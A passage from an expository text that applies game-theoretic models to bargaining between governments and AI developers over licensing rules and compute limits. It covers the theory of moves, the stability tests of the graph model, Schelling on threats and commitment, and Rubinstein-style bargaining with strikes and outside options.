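Brams's rules count only the payoffs in the final state. The chapter compares this with an election, in which most politicians care about winning and not about the campaign. But a developer that spends two years abroad loses two years of sales at home, even if it returns. Once payoffs along the way count, a party may also prefer going round the circle to staying in a bad state.

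Olsen and Sen (2013), in *On the Rationality of Cycling in the Theory of Moves Framework*, give the example of a price war. The shops may end up charging what they charged at the start, but they sell goods at every price on the way. In Olsen and Sen's model, each party collects a payoff for as long as play remains in a state, and the parties choose how long to wait before moving, subject to a minimum for each state. If there is no maximum wait, Olsen and Sen propose comparing each party's payoff in the starting state with its average payoff over a full circle at the fastest pace. The parties should cycle if the average is higher for all of them.

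Applying the test to the licensing example requires treating the ranks as amounts, so the result is only an illustration. Over the cycle, each party gets 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. Both parties start below this average only when the rules are light and the developer is abroad, where the government gets 2 and the developer gets 1. In each of the other three states, at least one party already has a 3 or a 4.

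Part of this result doesn't depend on the numbers. Light rules with the developer in the country is the developer's best state, and strict rules with the developer in the country is the government's best. A party's average over the circle can't exceed its best payoff, so the test always fails from these two states. Light rules with the developer abroad is the developer's worst state, so any average is better and the developer always passes the test from there, but the government might not. If the government valued strict rules with the developer abroad at −10 instead of 1, its average would fall from 2.5 to −0.25, and it would prefer to stay at light rules with the developer abroad.

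Passing the test may not be enough to keep the cycle going. Olsen and Sen state, without giving the proof, that moving at the fastest pace is a Nash equilibrium when the test is passed. This doesn't seem to hold in the licensing example. Suppose the rules are currently light, the developer is in the country, and each state lasts one month. If the government tightens the rules, it receives 4, 1 and 2 over the next three months, a total of 7, before the developer returns. If it does nothing, it receives 3 each month, a total of 9. A government that cares about its average payoff would therefore wait as long as it could, and without a maximum waiting time it would never tighten the rules.

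Olsen and Sen's calculations for games with a maximum time per circle support the same conclusion. A party should never spend more than the minimum time in the worse of the two states where it has to move, but it may gain by staying longer in the better one. In this game, the government waits while the rules are light and the developer is in the country. The developer leaves as soon as the rules become strict and returns as soon as they become light. If the government can wait nine months and every other state lasts one month, a circle takes 12 months, and average payoffs rise to about 2.8 for the government and 3.5 for the developer. The parties still cycle, but they spend three quarters of their time in one state, so an observer might think the arrangement is stable apart from occasional crises.

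### Stone's criticism and Brams's reply

The theory's supporters claimed that it explains the structure of a game, such as who moves and when, which other models have to assume. They also said it offered new ways to analyze repeated interactions. The political scientist Randall Stone rejected these claims in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations* (2001) and called the theory fundamentally flawed. He also reanalyzed several articles that had applied it to actual cases, and argued that ordinary game theory could provide models that fit their stories better.

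Brams (2001), in *Response to Randall Stone*, replied that Stone had misunderstood the theory and was mistaken about how to apply and test a scientific theory. He thought Stone wanted to restore an orthodoxy. He also suggested that the theory was especially suitable for studying *path dependence*, in which outcomes depend on the route the parties take, and that it could help explain why people sometimes make moves that leave them immediately worse off.

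The licensing example supports Stone's view of the game's structure. Ericson and Zeager quote Gilboa (1995), who says the theory turns a table of choices into a game of successive moves, makes that game finite by certain rules, and solves it by backward induction. Any game theorist could write down the same game, but the order of turns and the stopping rule are still assumptions. Allowing three moves instead of four changes who gets their preferred outcome.

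Brams has a better case on path dependence. A table of simultaneous choices has no starting state, so it can't represent the difference between a government that is considering strict rules and one that already has them. In the stag hunt, his theory also explains why a party would make a first move that initially leaves it worse off, which a model of one-step responses can't. But exactly how the outcome depends on the starting state may come from the theory's stopping rule, so we would need evidence about how real parties expect a dispute to end before relying on that part of the theory.

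*Theory of Moves* acknowledges that there is no sure way to tell which rules fit a given situation. It also warns that some moves in the table may be impossible in practice, and gives the example of the biblical Samson, who can't make the secret of his strength a secret again after revealing it to Delilah. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the trained system work, can stop distributing them but can't recover the copies. Any cycle that requires the developer to recover them will therefore end after the first round.

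### Three or more parties

A third party can deter an attack by being ready to exploit it. The chapter illustrates this with a *truel*, a duel among three people who each have one bullet and never miss. Each wants above all to survive, and then wants as few of the others as possible to survive. If they have to choose at the same time, all three fire, and each has a one in four chance of living. If they can wait and look ahead, nobody fires, because whoever shot first would have no bullet left and the remaining opponent would shoot them.

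Brams and Ismail extend the theory of moves to any finite number of parties and choices. They prove that, if no party is indifferent between any two states, at least one nonmyopic equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other state is better for one party without being worse for another. In one of their examples, three parties rank eight states, with higher numbers being better. Parties that look only one step ahead would stop only at a state they rank 4, 5 and 4. By Brams and Ismail's reasoning, farsighted parties end at a state they rank 5, 6 and 5. The third party could move from there to a state it ranks 6, but it stays because the others' responses would then lead to a state it ranks 4.

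The proof assumes that the players can't repeat moves that take them back to a state they have already visited. The theorem therefore shows how good the outcome can be if the parties settle, but not that three governments free to reopen old questions will settle.

An invented game shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Three governments take turns chairing talks on a compute ceiling. The chair can concede, which ends the talks, or pass the chair to the next government. A government that concedes signs terms written by the government before it in the rotation. It receives 1, the government that wrote the terms receives 2, and the third 0. If nobody ever concedes, all three receive 0.

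Suppose each government always does the same thing when it holds the chair, which game theorists call a *stationary* strategy. A government that expects the next chair to concede should pass, because it will then receive 2 instead of 1. A government that expects the next chair to pass should concede, because passing would get it at most 1 and possibly nothing. Each government must therefore do the opposite of the one after it. Two governments could do this if one conceded and the other passed, but with three in a circle, two neighbors would always do the same thing.

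The governments can solve the problem by counting turns. If the chair concedes on every odd turn and passes on every even one, no government gains by departing from the plan. But the governments then have to agree on which turn was the first, and a government must sometimes concede and sometimes pass in positions that differ only in the turn number. Brams and Ismail mention similar games, called Dynkin games, in which the player whose turn it is can only quit or continue.

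Governments can also move together. Chwe's 1994 work on farsighted stability belongs to a group of theories that include moves by *coalitions*, groups of parties that act jointly. In these theories, as Heitzig (2026) summarizes them in *Does the grand coalition form?*, a state is stable if no coalition can begin a chain of moves that ends at a state all its members prefer. Two governments might leave a compute agreement, for example, if they expected a third to follow and the three of them to sign a stricter one. Heitzig points out that these theories contain no probabilities and no account of the path, so we can use them to find where the parties could rest but not to predict whether they will get there.

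Heitzig's own model follows the path. Its motivating example is a group of countries that link their carbon markets and coordinate their emissions caps. Agreements can sit inside larger agreements, as when two regional markets join. All members must approve a new agreement, and they share the gain it produces. In one version of the model, a single member can cancel an agreement, which also ends any larger agreement built on it. The agreements bind their members while they last, so the parties have more enforcement than in the licensing example, but not enough to stop a member from leaving.

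Only an agreement that includes everybody is permanent once made, so the parties either reach full agreement or go on forever forming and dissolving smaller ones. Heitzig proves that three parties always reach full agreement. Any number of parties will reach it if each prefers every form of full agreement to every partial one. In the carbon example, a large seller of permits might not meet this condition, because it could earn more in a market that excluded a competitor.

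Impatience also helps the parties reach full agreement. If they care little enough about future periods, they never gain by canceling an agreement to get a better one, so they only merge, and they reach full agreement within *n* − 1 steps, where *n* is the number of parties. Patient parties can hold out for a larger share. Heitzig notes that faster negotiations have the same effect as patience, because each failed round takes less time. If governments used automated negotiators that exchanged offers in seconds, they would be in the range where full agreement is hardest to guarantee.

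Heitzig constructed a four-country example in which two pairs of countries alternately form and dissolve, and the four never reach full agreement. Every country would prefer some form of full agreement to the cycle. But each form can be reached from only one particular state, where the countries it would disadvantage can veto it. This happens because the countries share the gain from an agreement, measured relative to the state in which they sign it. Whichever countries hold the advantage in that state refuse to lock in a division based on it, and the advantage keeps passing from one to another.

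This example depends on an earlier, weaker definition of a profitable move. Under the current definition, no cycle can follow a fixed schedule, because some party always reaches a state that it would rather not leave. Heitzig leaves open whether the parties can cycle forever at random.

The model also assumes that the parties can pay one another any amount in compensation. Without such payments, a full agreement would still last once signed, but many of the guarantees that the parties will ever sign one disappear. Compensation might be difficult in an agreement on AI, because a government may believe that no payment can make up for falling behind in military technology.

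## How an expected counter-move can hold a restriction in place

A government may keep its rules light simply because it expects the developer to leave if it tightens them. It doesn't have to work out how the whole dispute would end or how many moves remain, so it needs less foresight than a party in the theory of moves.

The *graph model for conflict resolution*, which Kilgour, Hipel and Fang introduced in 1987, formalizes this kind of caution. An analyst lists the states, the moves each party can make between them and each party's ranking of the states. The analyst then checks whether each party has a reason to leave each state, which depends on which replies that party takes seriously. A reply is a *sanction* if it leaves the party that moved first no better off than before it moved, whether or not anyone intends it as a punishment.

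Moves in a graph model can be irreversible. An often-studied example is a pollution dispute in Elmira, Ontario, where the environment ministry found contamination and ordered the chemical company Uniroyal to clean it up. In Kato's *State Definition for Conflict Analysis with Four-valued Logic* (2022), the ministry could modify the order, the local government could press for the original one, and Uniroyal could prolong its appeal, accept the order or abandon its plants. These five options give 32 combinations, but only nine are feasible states. In one of them Uniroyal has permanently abandoned its plants, and Kato regards that possibility as the company's strong bargaining card. The developer in the licensing example can also threaten to leave, but it could later return.

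### Four tests of stability

The tests use definitions from *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026). For party *i* in state *s*, Rᵢ(s) is the set of states it can reach by one move of its own, and Rᵢ⁺(s) contains only those it prefers to *s*. R₋ᵢ and R₋ᵢ⁺ are the same sets for the other parties, and s ≽ᵢ t means that party *i* likes *s* at least as much as *t*.

| Test | State s is stable for party i if | Sanctions that count |
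|---|---|---|
| Nash | Rᵢ⁺(s) is empty | None |
| General metarational | for every s₁ in Rᵢ⁺(s) there is an s₂ in R₋ᵢ(s₁) with s ≽ᵢ s₂ | Any that the others can impose |
| Symmetric metarational | the same holds, and s ≽ᵢ s₃ for every s₃ in Rᵢ(s₂) | Those that party i cannot escape |
| Sequential | for every s₁ in Rᵢ⁺(s) there is an s₂ in R₋ᵢ⁺(s₁) with s ≽ᵢ s₂ | Those that the others would want to impose |

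Under the Nash test, a party stays where it is only if it has no improving move. Under the general test, it also stays if the others could answer every improving move with a sanction, even if imposing that sanction would ruin them. Under the symmetric test, the party can respond to a sanction, so the sanction counts only if no response would leave the party better off than it was at the start. Under the sequential test, a sanction counts only if whoever imposes it ends up better off by doing so.

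With three or more parties, a sanction can consist of several moves, as long as no party moves twice in a row. A sanction counts in the sequential test only if each move benefits the party making it.

A state that passes the Nash test also passes the other three, and a state that passes either the symmetric or the sequential test also passes the general one. Kato confirmed these relations with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A state can pass the symmetric test and fail the sequential one, or the reverse. A state that passes a test for every party is an equilibrium under that test.

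### The licensing example under the four tests

| State | Tests passed for the government | Tests passed for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules, developer stays | General, symmetric, sequential | All four |
| Strict rules, developer stays | All four | General, sequential |
| Strict rules, developer abroad | None | All four |
| Light rules, developer abroad | All four | None |

Under light rules with the developer in the country, the government could improve from 3 to 4 by tightening the rules. The developer could then leave, which would put the government at 1. Loosening the rules would then raise the government only to 2, still below its original 3, so it can't escape the sanction. The developer would want to leave because it would go from 2 to 3. This state therefore passes all three tests that involve sanctions.

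Under strict rules, the developer could improve from 2 to 3 by leaving. The government could then improve from 1 to 2 by loosening the rules, which would put the developer in its worst state. Strict rules therefore pass the general and sequential tests. They fail the symmetric test because the developer could then return to light rules, its best state. The sanction here is a concession, which hurts the developer only because the developer has already paid to move, and only until it returns.

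Neither outcome with the developer abroad is an equilibrium. If the rules are strict, the government gains by loosening them, and the developer's only reply is to return, which helps the government further. If the rules are light, the developer gains by returning. The government can then tighten the rules, but the developer still prefers being home under strict rules to being abroad under light ones.

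The same two states survived in the theory of moves, but the graph model shows that light rules are more secure than strict ones. Light rules hold because the government can't undo the damage of the developer's departure. Strict rules hold only if the developer doesn't count on coming back. Even the symmetric test stops too early here, because the government would want to tighten the rules again after the developer returned. A developer that expected this would see no lasting gain in leaving.

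The government could try to block this escape by refusing to readmit a developer that leaves. If the rankings stayed the same, strict rules would then pass the symmetric test too. But if the developer misjudged and left anyway, the government would loosen the rules for the remaining firms and the exchange would stop there. Both parties would be worse off than if the developer had stayed, under either strict or loose rules, and neither could do better unless the government lifted the ban on returning.

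Ericson and Zeager used nearly the same game for a dispute in the 1990s between Eritrea and international donors over the return of refugees. The donors' ranking differs from the developer's only in its top two places, and all the test results are the same. Eritrea impeded the refugees' return, hoping to get more aid. The dispute was resolved only after one side reconsidered what it could accept, which made partial repatriation with modest aid possible. The tests can't predict such a change, because they take the list of options as given.

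### Restraint between rivals

We can apply the same tests to the state in which both parties hold back or give way in the three standard games.

| Game | Nash | General | Symmetric | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Chicken | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stag hunt | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the theory of moves, a party holds back from racing because it expects its rival to follow. The rival would want to follow, and the first party couldn't escape by holding back again alone, because it would then get only a 1. Joint restraint can therefore last without an outside power if each party sees the other's move in time to answer it. In the three refugee crises that Ericson and Zeager modeled as prisoner's dilemmas, both sides ended up cooperating. But mutual racing also passes all four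 tests.

In Chicken, a driver who abandons the compromise and stands firm raises their payoff from 3 to 4. The other driver could punish this by standing firm too, but their own payoff would then fall from 2 to 1. The compromise passes the general and symmetric tests because the punishment is possible and the first driver can't escape it. It fails the sequential test because the other driver wouldn't want to carry the punishment out.

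This matters for AI agreements because greater fear of a race can make the threat of one less credible. If each party would rather race than fall behind, the prospect of a race deters a breach. But if they come to believe that a race would be worse than falling behind, they are playing Chicken, and a party that breaks the agreement can expect its rival to give way.

### Threats and commitments

Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings matches the sequential test. A party makes a threat when it says it will do something it would prefer not to do when the time comes, and a warning when it only points out what it would have reason to do anyway.

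A developer that says "if you tighten the rules, we will leave" is giving a warning if it would rather leave than accept strict rules, as this developer would. If it preferred strict rules to leaving, the same sentence would be a threat. Light rules would still pass the general and symmetric tests, because the developer could still leave and hurt the government. But they would fail the sequential test, and a government that knew the developer's preferences would tighten the rules.

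A *credible threat* is one that the threatening party would want to carry out if the threat failed. To make a threat credible, a party must change its own incentives. Schelling called this commitment, and gave the example of a driver who speeds up until he can't stop. Once the other driver realizes this, he knows that only he can prevent the crash. A party can also hand the decision to an agent who gains by carrying out the threat, or stake its reputation on carrying it out.

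A developer's public vow to leave is credible only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose that leaving would cost the developer £2 billion more than staying under strict rules. If breaking the vow would cost it only £1 billion in lost reputation, it will still stay. If breaking the vow would cost more than £2 billion, the threat is credible. But if the government tightens the rules anyway, the developer will then have to leave even though it would have preferred to stay.

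Staking a reputation on a demand works only if others can see both the demand and the result. It also favors a party with many similar negotiations under way. Schelling's example was a union that deals with several employers, bargaining with an employer that deals with only one union. An AI company that bargains with ten governments can likewise argue that a concession to one would bring demands from the other nine. A government that licenses many companies can make the same argument.

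A party can defend itself by committing first. If the legislature has already passed strict rules that ministers can't waive, the developer's vow to leave can't prevent those rules and can only lead to the departure both sides wanted to avoid.

Threats also depend on promises. The developer's threat is useless unless the government believes the developer will stay if the rules remain light. Schelling thought that a promise needs both enforcement and some way of detecting a breach, and arms agreements may lack both.

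*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make a promise of this kind, committing itself not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. It could send costly signals, which convey its intentions or change its incentives. It could also foreclose the option by taking steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible. In the graph model, a signal may only change what others believe about a move, while foreclosure removes the move from the graph. Foreclosure should therefore be more durable if a later government might have different intentions, but a state may hesitate to give up an option it can't recover.

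### Brams's threat power

Brams added threats to the theory of moves with the idea of *threat power*. In Ericson and Zeager's account, the parties communicate before anyone moves, and one threatens to force play to a *breakdown state* that is worse for both than the outcome the threatener wants. The threatener ranks the desired outcome *x* and the breakdown state *x′*, and the other party ranks them *y* and *y′*. The threatener must prefer the desired outcome (*x* > *x′*), and the threat is *real* only if the other party does too (*y* > *y′*).

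A party making a *compellent* threat keeps to its course whatever the other party does, while a party making a *deterrent* threat changes course if the other fails to comply. These conditions are necessary for a threat to be credible, but not sufficient.

In the licensing example, the developer can make a deterrent threat to leave and stay away if the rules become strict. The government could then get at most a 2, so it does better by keeping the rules light and getting a 3. The government can also make a real threat in support of strict rules, which is to loosen them if the developer leaves, moving play to a state that is worse for both. But this threat doesn't work, because the developer can then reach its best state by coming back under the light rules. Threat power therefore favors the state that also passed the symmetric test.

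Some threats, if carried out, would leave the party making them in its own worst state. In Ericson and Zeager's model of the 1980 Cuban refugee crisis, the United States initially admits Cuban refugees and Cuba restricts emigration. Cuba would gain by letting people leave. The United States could respond by turning them away, which would leave Cuba worse off than at the start, but the United States likes that outcome least. If the United States has threat power, it can still keep the original arrangement in place by threatening to turn the refugees away.

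Under these rankings, the original arrangement passes the graph model's general and symmetric tests but fails the sequential one. Cuba let people leave, and the United States kept admitting them. The 1965 crisis, with slightly different rankings, gives the same test results and ended the same way. The sequential test was the better guide to what happened in both cases, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

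Brams acknowledged that carrying out such a threat is rational only if the parties will deal with each other again, so that a reputation for toughness can make up for the loss. Ericson and Zeager object that his model contains no such repeated dealings, and add that including them would be hard because ranks can't be weighed against one another over time. Suppose carrying out a threat costs a developer £3 billion and wins it light rules for the future. The developer's ranking of the outcomes could be the same whether light rules are worth £1 billion or £100 million a year, but it would recover the cost in three years in the first case and thirty in the second.

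The problem becomes worse when both parties can make threats. In two of the five two-by-two games in Ericson and Zeager's study, the parties' threats lead to different outcomes. In Brams's theory, the result then depends on who can endure the breakdown state longer, which can't be determined from ranks either. Ericson and Zeager prefer Willson's two-pass rule because threats then arise from the moves themselves. Their objection leaves open whether a reputation can make threats worthwhile when they also hurt the party making them. Answering that requires payoff amounts and a model of many periods.

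### What the parties believe about each other

The tests so far assume that each party knows what the other can do and wants to do. In practice, a developer may spend months trying to convince ministers that it can and would leave, while its conduct stays the same. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, adds such *state-preserving actions* to the graph model. Announcements, leaks and military exercises leave the state unchanged but change what others believe about which moves are available and who would want to make them.

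The government's beliefs about what the developer can do affect all three tests that involve sanctions, while its beliefs about what the developer intends to do affect only the sequential test. If the government learned from a leak that the developer's planned site abroad had no electricity supply, it would have less reason to keep the rules light under any of these tests. If it learned instead that the developer's board had voted never to leave, it would be as cautious as before under the general or symmetric test.

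Kato also shows that evidence the other party can respond can only add to the states a party considers stable, while evidence that the other party can't respond can only remove some. Evidence about a party's own options has the opposite effect. For example, a government that learns it has the legal power to tighten the rules is now tempted to do so.

The 1995 negotiations that merged two rival DVD formats show why the difference between capability and intention matters. A technical working group of computer companies could impose a sanction in every phase of the talks, so the general test gives the same result throughout. Kato finds that the sequential test can give different results for different phases, because its results depend on whether the group would have acted.

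Evidence can also conflict. Kato allows a belief to have evidence for it, evidence against it, both or neither. Parties differ in how they act when evidence is missing or conflicting. Some act as if a move is available whenever there is any evidence for it. If the government does this and has once seen evidence that the developer can leave, it will keep acting as if the developer can leave, despite any later denial.

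This result relies on the assumption that evidence accumulates and is never withdrawn. Real governments discount sources that have misled them, so they may ignore a third announcement from a developer that has bluffed twice. The model is therefore more useful for judging the immediate effect of a single announcement than for following a long series.

### When the sanction lies close to catastrophe

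Kato's example of nuclear escalation combines these problems. Nations A and B can each escalate or de-escalate, and can reverse either choice. Once both have escalated, either can start a nuclear exchange, which can't be reversed. The two nations rank the possible states as follows, with 5 as the best outcome.

| State | A's rank | B's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both de-escalate | 5 | 4 |
| Only B escalates | 2 | 5 |
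| Both escalate | 4 | 2 |
| Only A escalates | 3 | 3 |
| Nuclear exchange | 1 | 1 |

One-step responses go round in a circle, as in the licensing example. B escalates, A follows, B backs down, A backs down too, and B is again tempted to escalate. Mutual de-escalation is therefore not Nash stable, but it passes the other three tests. If B escalates, A can respond in kind, and would want to, because this takes A from 2 to 4 and B from 5 to 2. From there, B can only back down alone or start a nuclear exchange, and it likes both less than mutual de-escalation.

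When only B escalates, A would like to respond in kind, but B could then start a nuclear exchange. A can't escape that sanction, so the state passes the general and symmetric tests. It fails the sequential test because B would never want the exchange, so the threat isn't credible. If A took every possible sanction seriously, however, that threat could hold A in its second-worst state.

In Kato's example, the intelligence about whether B can escalate is contradictory. If the analyst assumes that B can't, B has no improving move and mutual de-escalation becomes Nash stable. Kato calls one of the rules that make this assumption conservative, but it is risky because the apparent stability depends on B being unable to escalate, and some of the evidence indicates that it can. If the analyst assumes that B can escalate, mutual de-escalation depends on A's response.

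Kato then examines what happens if the parties rule out the nuclear exchange and every state one move away from it. Mutual escalation is one of those states, so A can no longer answer B's escalation by escalating too. With that deterrent gone, B can escalate without fear of a sanction, and mutual de-escalation fails all four tests.

An AI agreement could have the same weakness if the only response to a breach were to resume a race that the parties considered one step from disaster. Parties that refused to go that close would need another sanction, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips. That sanction would have to do enough harm to cancel the violator's gain from the breach, and the other parties would have to prefer imposing it to ignoring the breach.

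## Offers and threats when delay is costly

A government and a developer negotiating the height of a compute ceiling could settle on any number, not just a light or a strict rule, and both may lose money every month until they do. Rubinstein (1982) studied this kind of bargaining in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. In his model, two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds.

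### Why Rubinstein's players agree at once

The *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If d is 0.9 and each round takes a month, a whole pie next month is worth nine tenths of a pie today.

Suppose whoever makes an offer expects to get a share x. A responder who rejects today's offer will make the next one and receive x a month from now, which is worth dx today. The responder therefore accepts only offers of dx or more. The proposer offers exactly dx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). With d at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder about 0.474, and they agree in the first round.

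Shaked and Sutton later found a short proof that no other division is possible if the parties make only credible threats. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. A responder that refuses an offer can get at least m next month, so it never accepts less than dm, and M can be no more than 1 − dm. It can get no more than M next month, so it always accepts an offer above dM, and m must be at least 1 − dM. Therefore M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

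If the parties differ in patience, the same steps give the first proposer a share of (1 − d₁)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the responder's discount factor and d₂ the proposer's. Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.9 and a developer has one of 0.8. If the government makes the first offer, it gets 0.714. If the developer goes first, the developer gets 0.357, so in this case patience matters more than moving first. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for every round. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie.

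The exchange ends because we assume that both parties lose something from delay and that an accepted offer is binding. If delay brought no loss, d would be 1 and the last step of the proof would fail. Binding acceptance matters because, as Busch and Wen (1995) explain in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, it ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting. A responder therefore takes any offer worth at least as much to it as a rejection.

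### When an accepted offer does not bind

Suppose instead that the government and the developer are dividing £1 million of profit that arises every month, and that an agreement lasts only one month because nobody can enforce it for longer. They take turns making the offer, and if they fail to agree, they lose that month's profit.

If neither party lets the past affect its conduct, the responder gains nothing by rejecting an offer, since it will make the next one either way. It therefore accepts even an offer of nothing, and the proposer takes the whole £1 million. The next month the roles reverse and the other party takes everything, so the terms cycle every two months. The first proposer's share of the total value is still 1/(1 + d), because it collects one month before the other party in each cycle.

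Parties that do remember the past can reach many other results, whereas Rubinstein's model has only one. A developer that accepts a bad offer once may receive only bad offers afterwards, so it has a reason to reject an offer that is better than nothing. When d is 0.9, parties that exploit any sign of weakness in this way can maintain an equal split, or a split of 90 to 10, month after month.

The swings also depend on a rejection costing only one month's profit. In *Repeated bargaining*, a new pie arrives every period, but a rejected offer starts a dispute, and all new pies disappear until the players settle it. A responder can therefore block later pies by rejecting one offer. If the players' strategies don't depend on the past, this game has only one equilibrium, in which they agree every period.

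### Strikes between offers

Rubinstein's players can only wait between offers, but a party in a real dispute can also do damage. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) and *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (Haller and Holden, 1990), a union decides after each rejected offer whether to strike. If it strikes, neither side earns anything in that period; otherwise, its members keep working for the old wage while talks continue.

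Suppose the firm and the union share an income of 1 a month, the old wage gives the union 0.3, and d is 0.9 for both. A new contract lasts forever. The result depends on when both sides expect the union to strike.

| When the union strikes | Union's share if it makes the first offer |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.300 |
| After every rejection | 0.526 |
| Only after the firm rejects an offer | 0.668 |

The third pattern is best for the union because a proposer has to match what the responder would get by refusing. If the firm refuses the union's offer, a strike leaves it with nothing for a month, while the union still collects its old wage if it refuses the firm's offer. Let w be the union's share when it makes the offer and v its share when the firm does. The firm is willing to accept if 1 − w = 0.9(1 − v), and the union if v = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9w. These equations give w = 0.668 and v = 0.632.

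The union gives up 0.3 every month it strikes, so it needs a reason to strike. In this equilibrium, a union that failed to strike when expected would lose its credibility, and the old wage of 0.3 would continue. If it strikes, it gets nothing for a month and 0.632 a month after that, which is worth as much as a steady 0.568.

Because several outcomes are possible, the parties can also threaten each other with the bad ones, which can prolong a pointless strike. Suppose the firm makes the first offer and both sides expect three months of strikes, followed by a contract that gives the union 0.45. This is worth a steady 0.328 to the union and 0.401 to the firm. If the union called off the strikes early, it would get only its old 0.3. If the firm made a serious offer early, the union would take this as weakness and hold out for the third pattern, which would leave the firm with 0.368. Both therefore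 wait, although both would be better off signing the same contract on the first day.

In *Why Are There Strikes?*, Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) take the clearest lesson of Fernandez and Glazer's model to be that strikes can last longer when the old wage is low and the firm is profitable. In the example, the longest possible strike is three months if the firm makes the first offer, but an old wage of 0.1 would allow five. *Inefficient equilibria in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time* also finds that strikes can occur before an agreement only if the old wage is low enough, even if the parties' patience changes over time. A developer that switched off its models in the local market between offers would be using the same tactic, and by this reasoning it could keep them off for longer if it earned little under the existing rules.

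These strikes are a costly delay, but they can't become an endless cycle. The union can always reject every offer and keep working at the old wage of 0.3 a month. If it alternated forever between striking and working at that wage, it would average less than 0.3, so it would do better never to strike. Striking is worthwhile only if a better contract follows, and that contract ends the dispute because it is binding. A cycle can begin only when the contract expires or one side can break it.

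Most economists have explained strikes by the union's uncertainty about the firm's profits. A firm has reason to understate its profits, and a strike tests its claim because a profitable firm loses more from a stoppage. Chun and colleagues point out two difficulties with this explanation. Strikes almost disappear from many such models if offers can follow each other quickly, and a struggling firm could show the union its accounts. In Fernandez and Glazer's model, strikes can happen even when the union knows the firm's profits.

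Chun and colleagues object that this model's strategies for situations that never arise are complicated and hard to justify in the real world, and that it has too many equilibria to predict much. Bolt also showed in 1995 that the strategies behind the firm's worst outcome fail if the firm is less patient than the union, according to Houba and Wen's *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (2007). So the model shows that full information doesn't guarantee a quick agreement, but we can't use it to predict which negotiations will drag on.

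### Racing while the talks go on

Two rivals can also harm each other during negotiations by continuing to race. In Busch and Wen's model, two players bargain over a binding agreement worth 1 per period and play a prisoner's dilemma after every rejected offer. In the first example, each gets 0.4 if both hold back and nothing if both race. A player that races alone gets 0.6 and the other loses 0.2. In the second example, a player that races alone gets 0.9 and the other loses 1.1.

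The first game has many equilibria. A player that holds back while its rival races loses 0.2, and the rival gains 0.6. The rival can compensate the player for the 0.2 in its next offer and still be 0.4 ahead, so the players can use restraint during the talks as a reward. When d is 0.9, the first proposer's share can be as low as 0.316 or as high as 0.716, and some equilibria involve delay.

In the second game, holding back alone lowers a player's payoff by 1.1 and raises the rival's by only 0.9, so the rival would lose by compensating the player for it. The players would race after any rejection, whatever had happened before. Because their behaviour after a rejection can't vary, they agree at once on Rubinstein's shares. Greater danger for a party that holds back alone can therefore make the bargaining simpler, provided that the agreement is binding.

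### Alternatives to an agreement

A developer may also threaten to leave the talks for good. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two ways of predicting how much a party's alternative to a deal, or *outside option*, is worth in bargaining. The conventional method gives each party the value of its alternative and splits what remains equally. If the developer could get 0.3 elsewhere and the government nothing, the developer would receive 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65.

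The other method is to work out what the developer would actually do. In Rubinstein's model with d at 0.9, the developer, as responder, gets 0.474 by continuing to bargain, so it would never leave for an alternative worth 0.3. The government can ignore the threat, and the division stays the same. An alternative changes the division only if it is worth more than 0.474, and then the government has to match it but has no reason to offer more.

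| Value of leaving for the developer | Developer's share, conventional method | Developer's share if it leaves only when that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.474 |
| 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.474 |
| 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

In Binmore and colleagues' experiment, the second method predicted the outcomes better than the first. But when Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that bargaining would break off and who moved first, the results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. The outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Behavior still tended to shift in the predicted direction when the conditions changed. The principle is therefore a better guide to whether a threat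 to leave will matter than to the exact terms of a deal.

Income that a party receives during the talks works differently from an outside option. The union's old wage of 0.3 was also below 0.474, yet it helped raise the union's share from 0.526 to 0.668 because the union could collect it while considering the firm's offers. Similarly, a developer with temporary contracts abroad could use them to hold out for better terms at home, even if moving abroad permanently were worth too little to be a threat. In the licensing example, the developer can come back after it leaves, so leaving is more like a strike than an outside option.

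### Concessions by installment

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) examine bargaining in which promises aren't binding. A potential aggressor demands concessions from a weaker country and can start a war at any time. One large payment is unlikely to buy peace, because war is usually just as attractive to the aggressor once it has the money. A stream of small payments can keep the peace, because the aggressor would lose the remaining payments if it attacked. The weaker country keeps paying as long as it would lose more in a war than it pays and it expects a war if it cuts the payments. Schwarz and Sonin mention medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual contributions.

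An example with invented figures illustrates this for a limit on compute. Suppose a developer could gain £100 million by leaving the country for good, and its departure would cost the government £200 million. The government could let the developer exceed the limit for one very large training run, worth £120 million to the company. But leaving would still be worth £100 million after the run, so the developer would complete the run and then leave.

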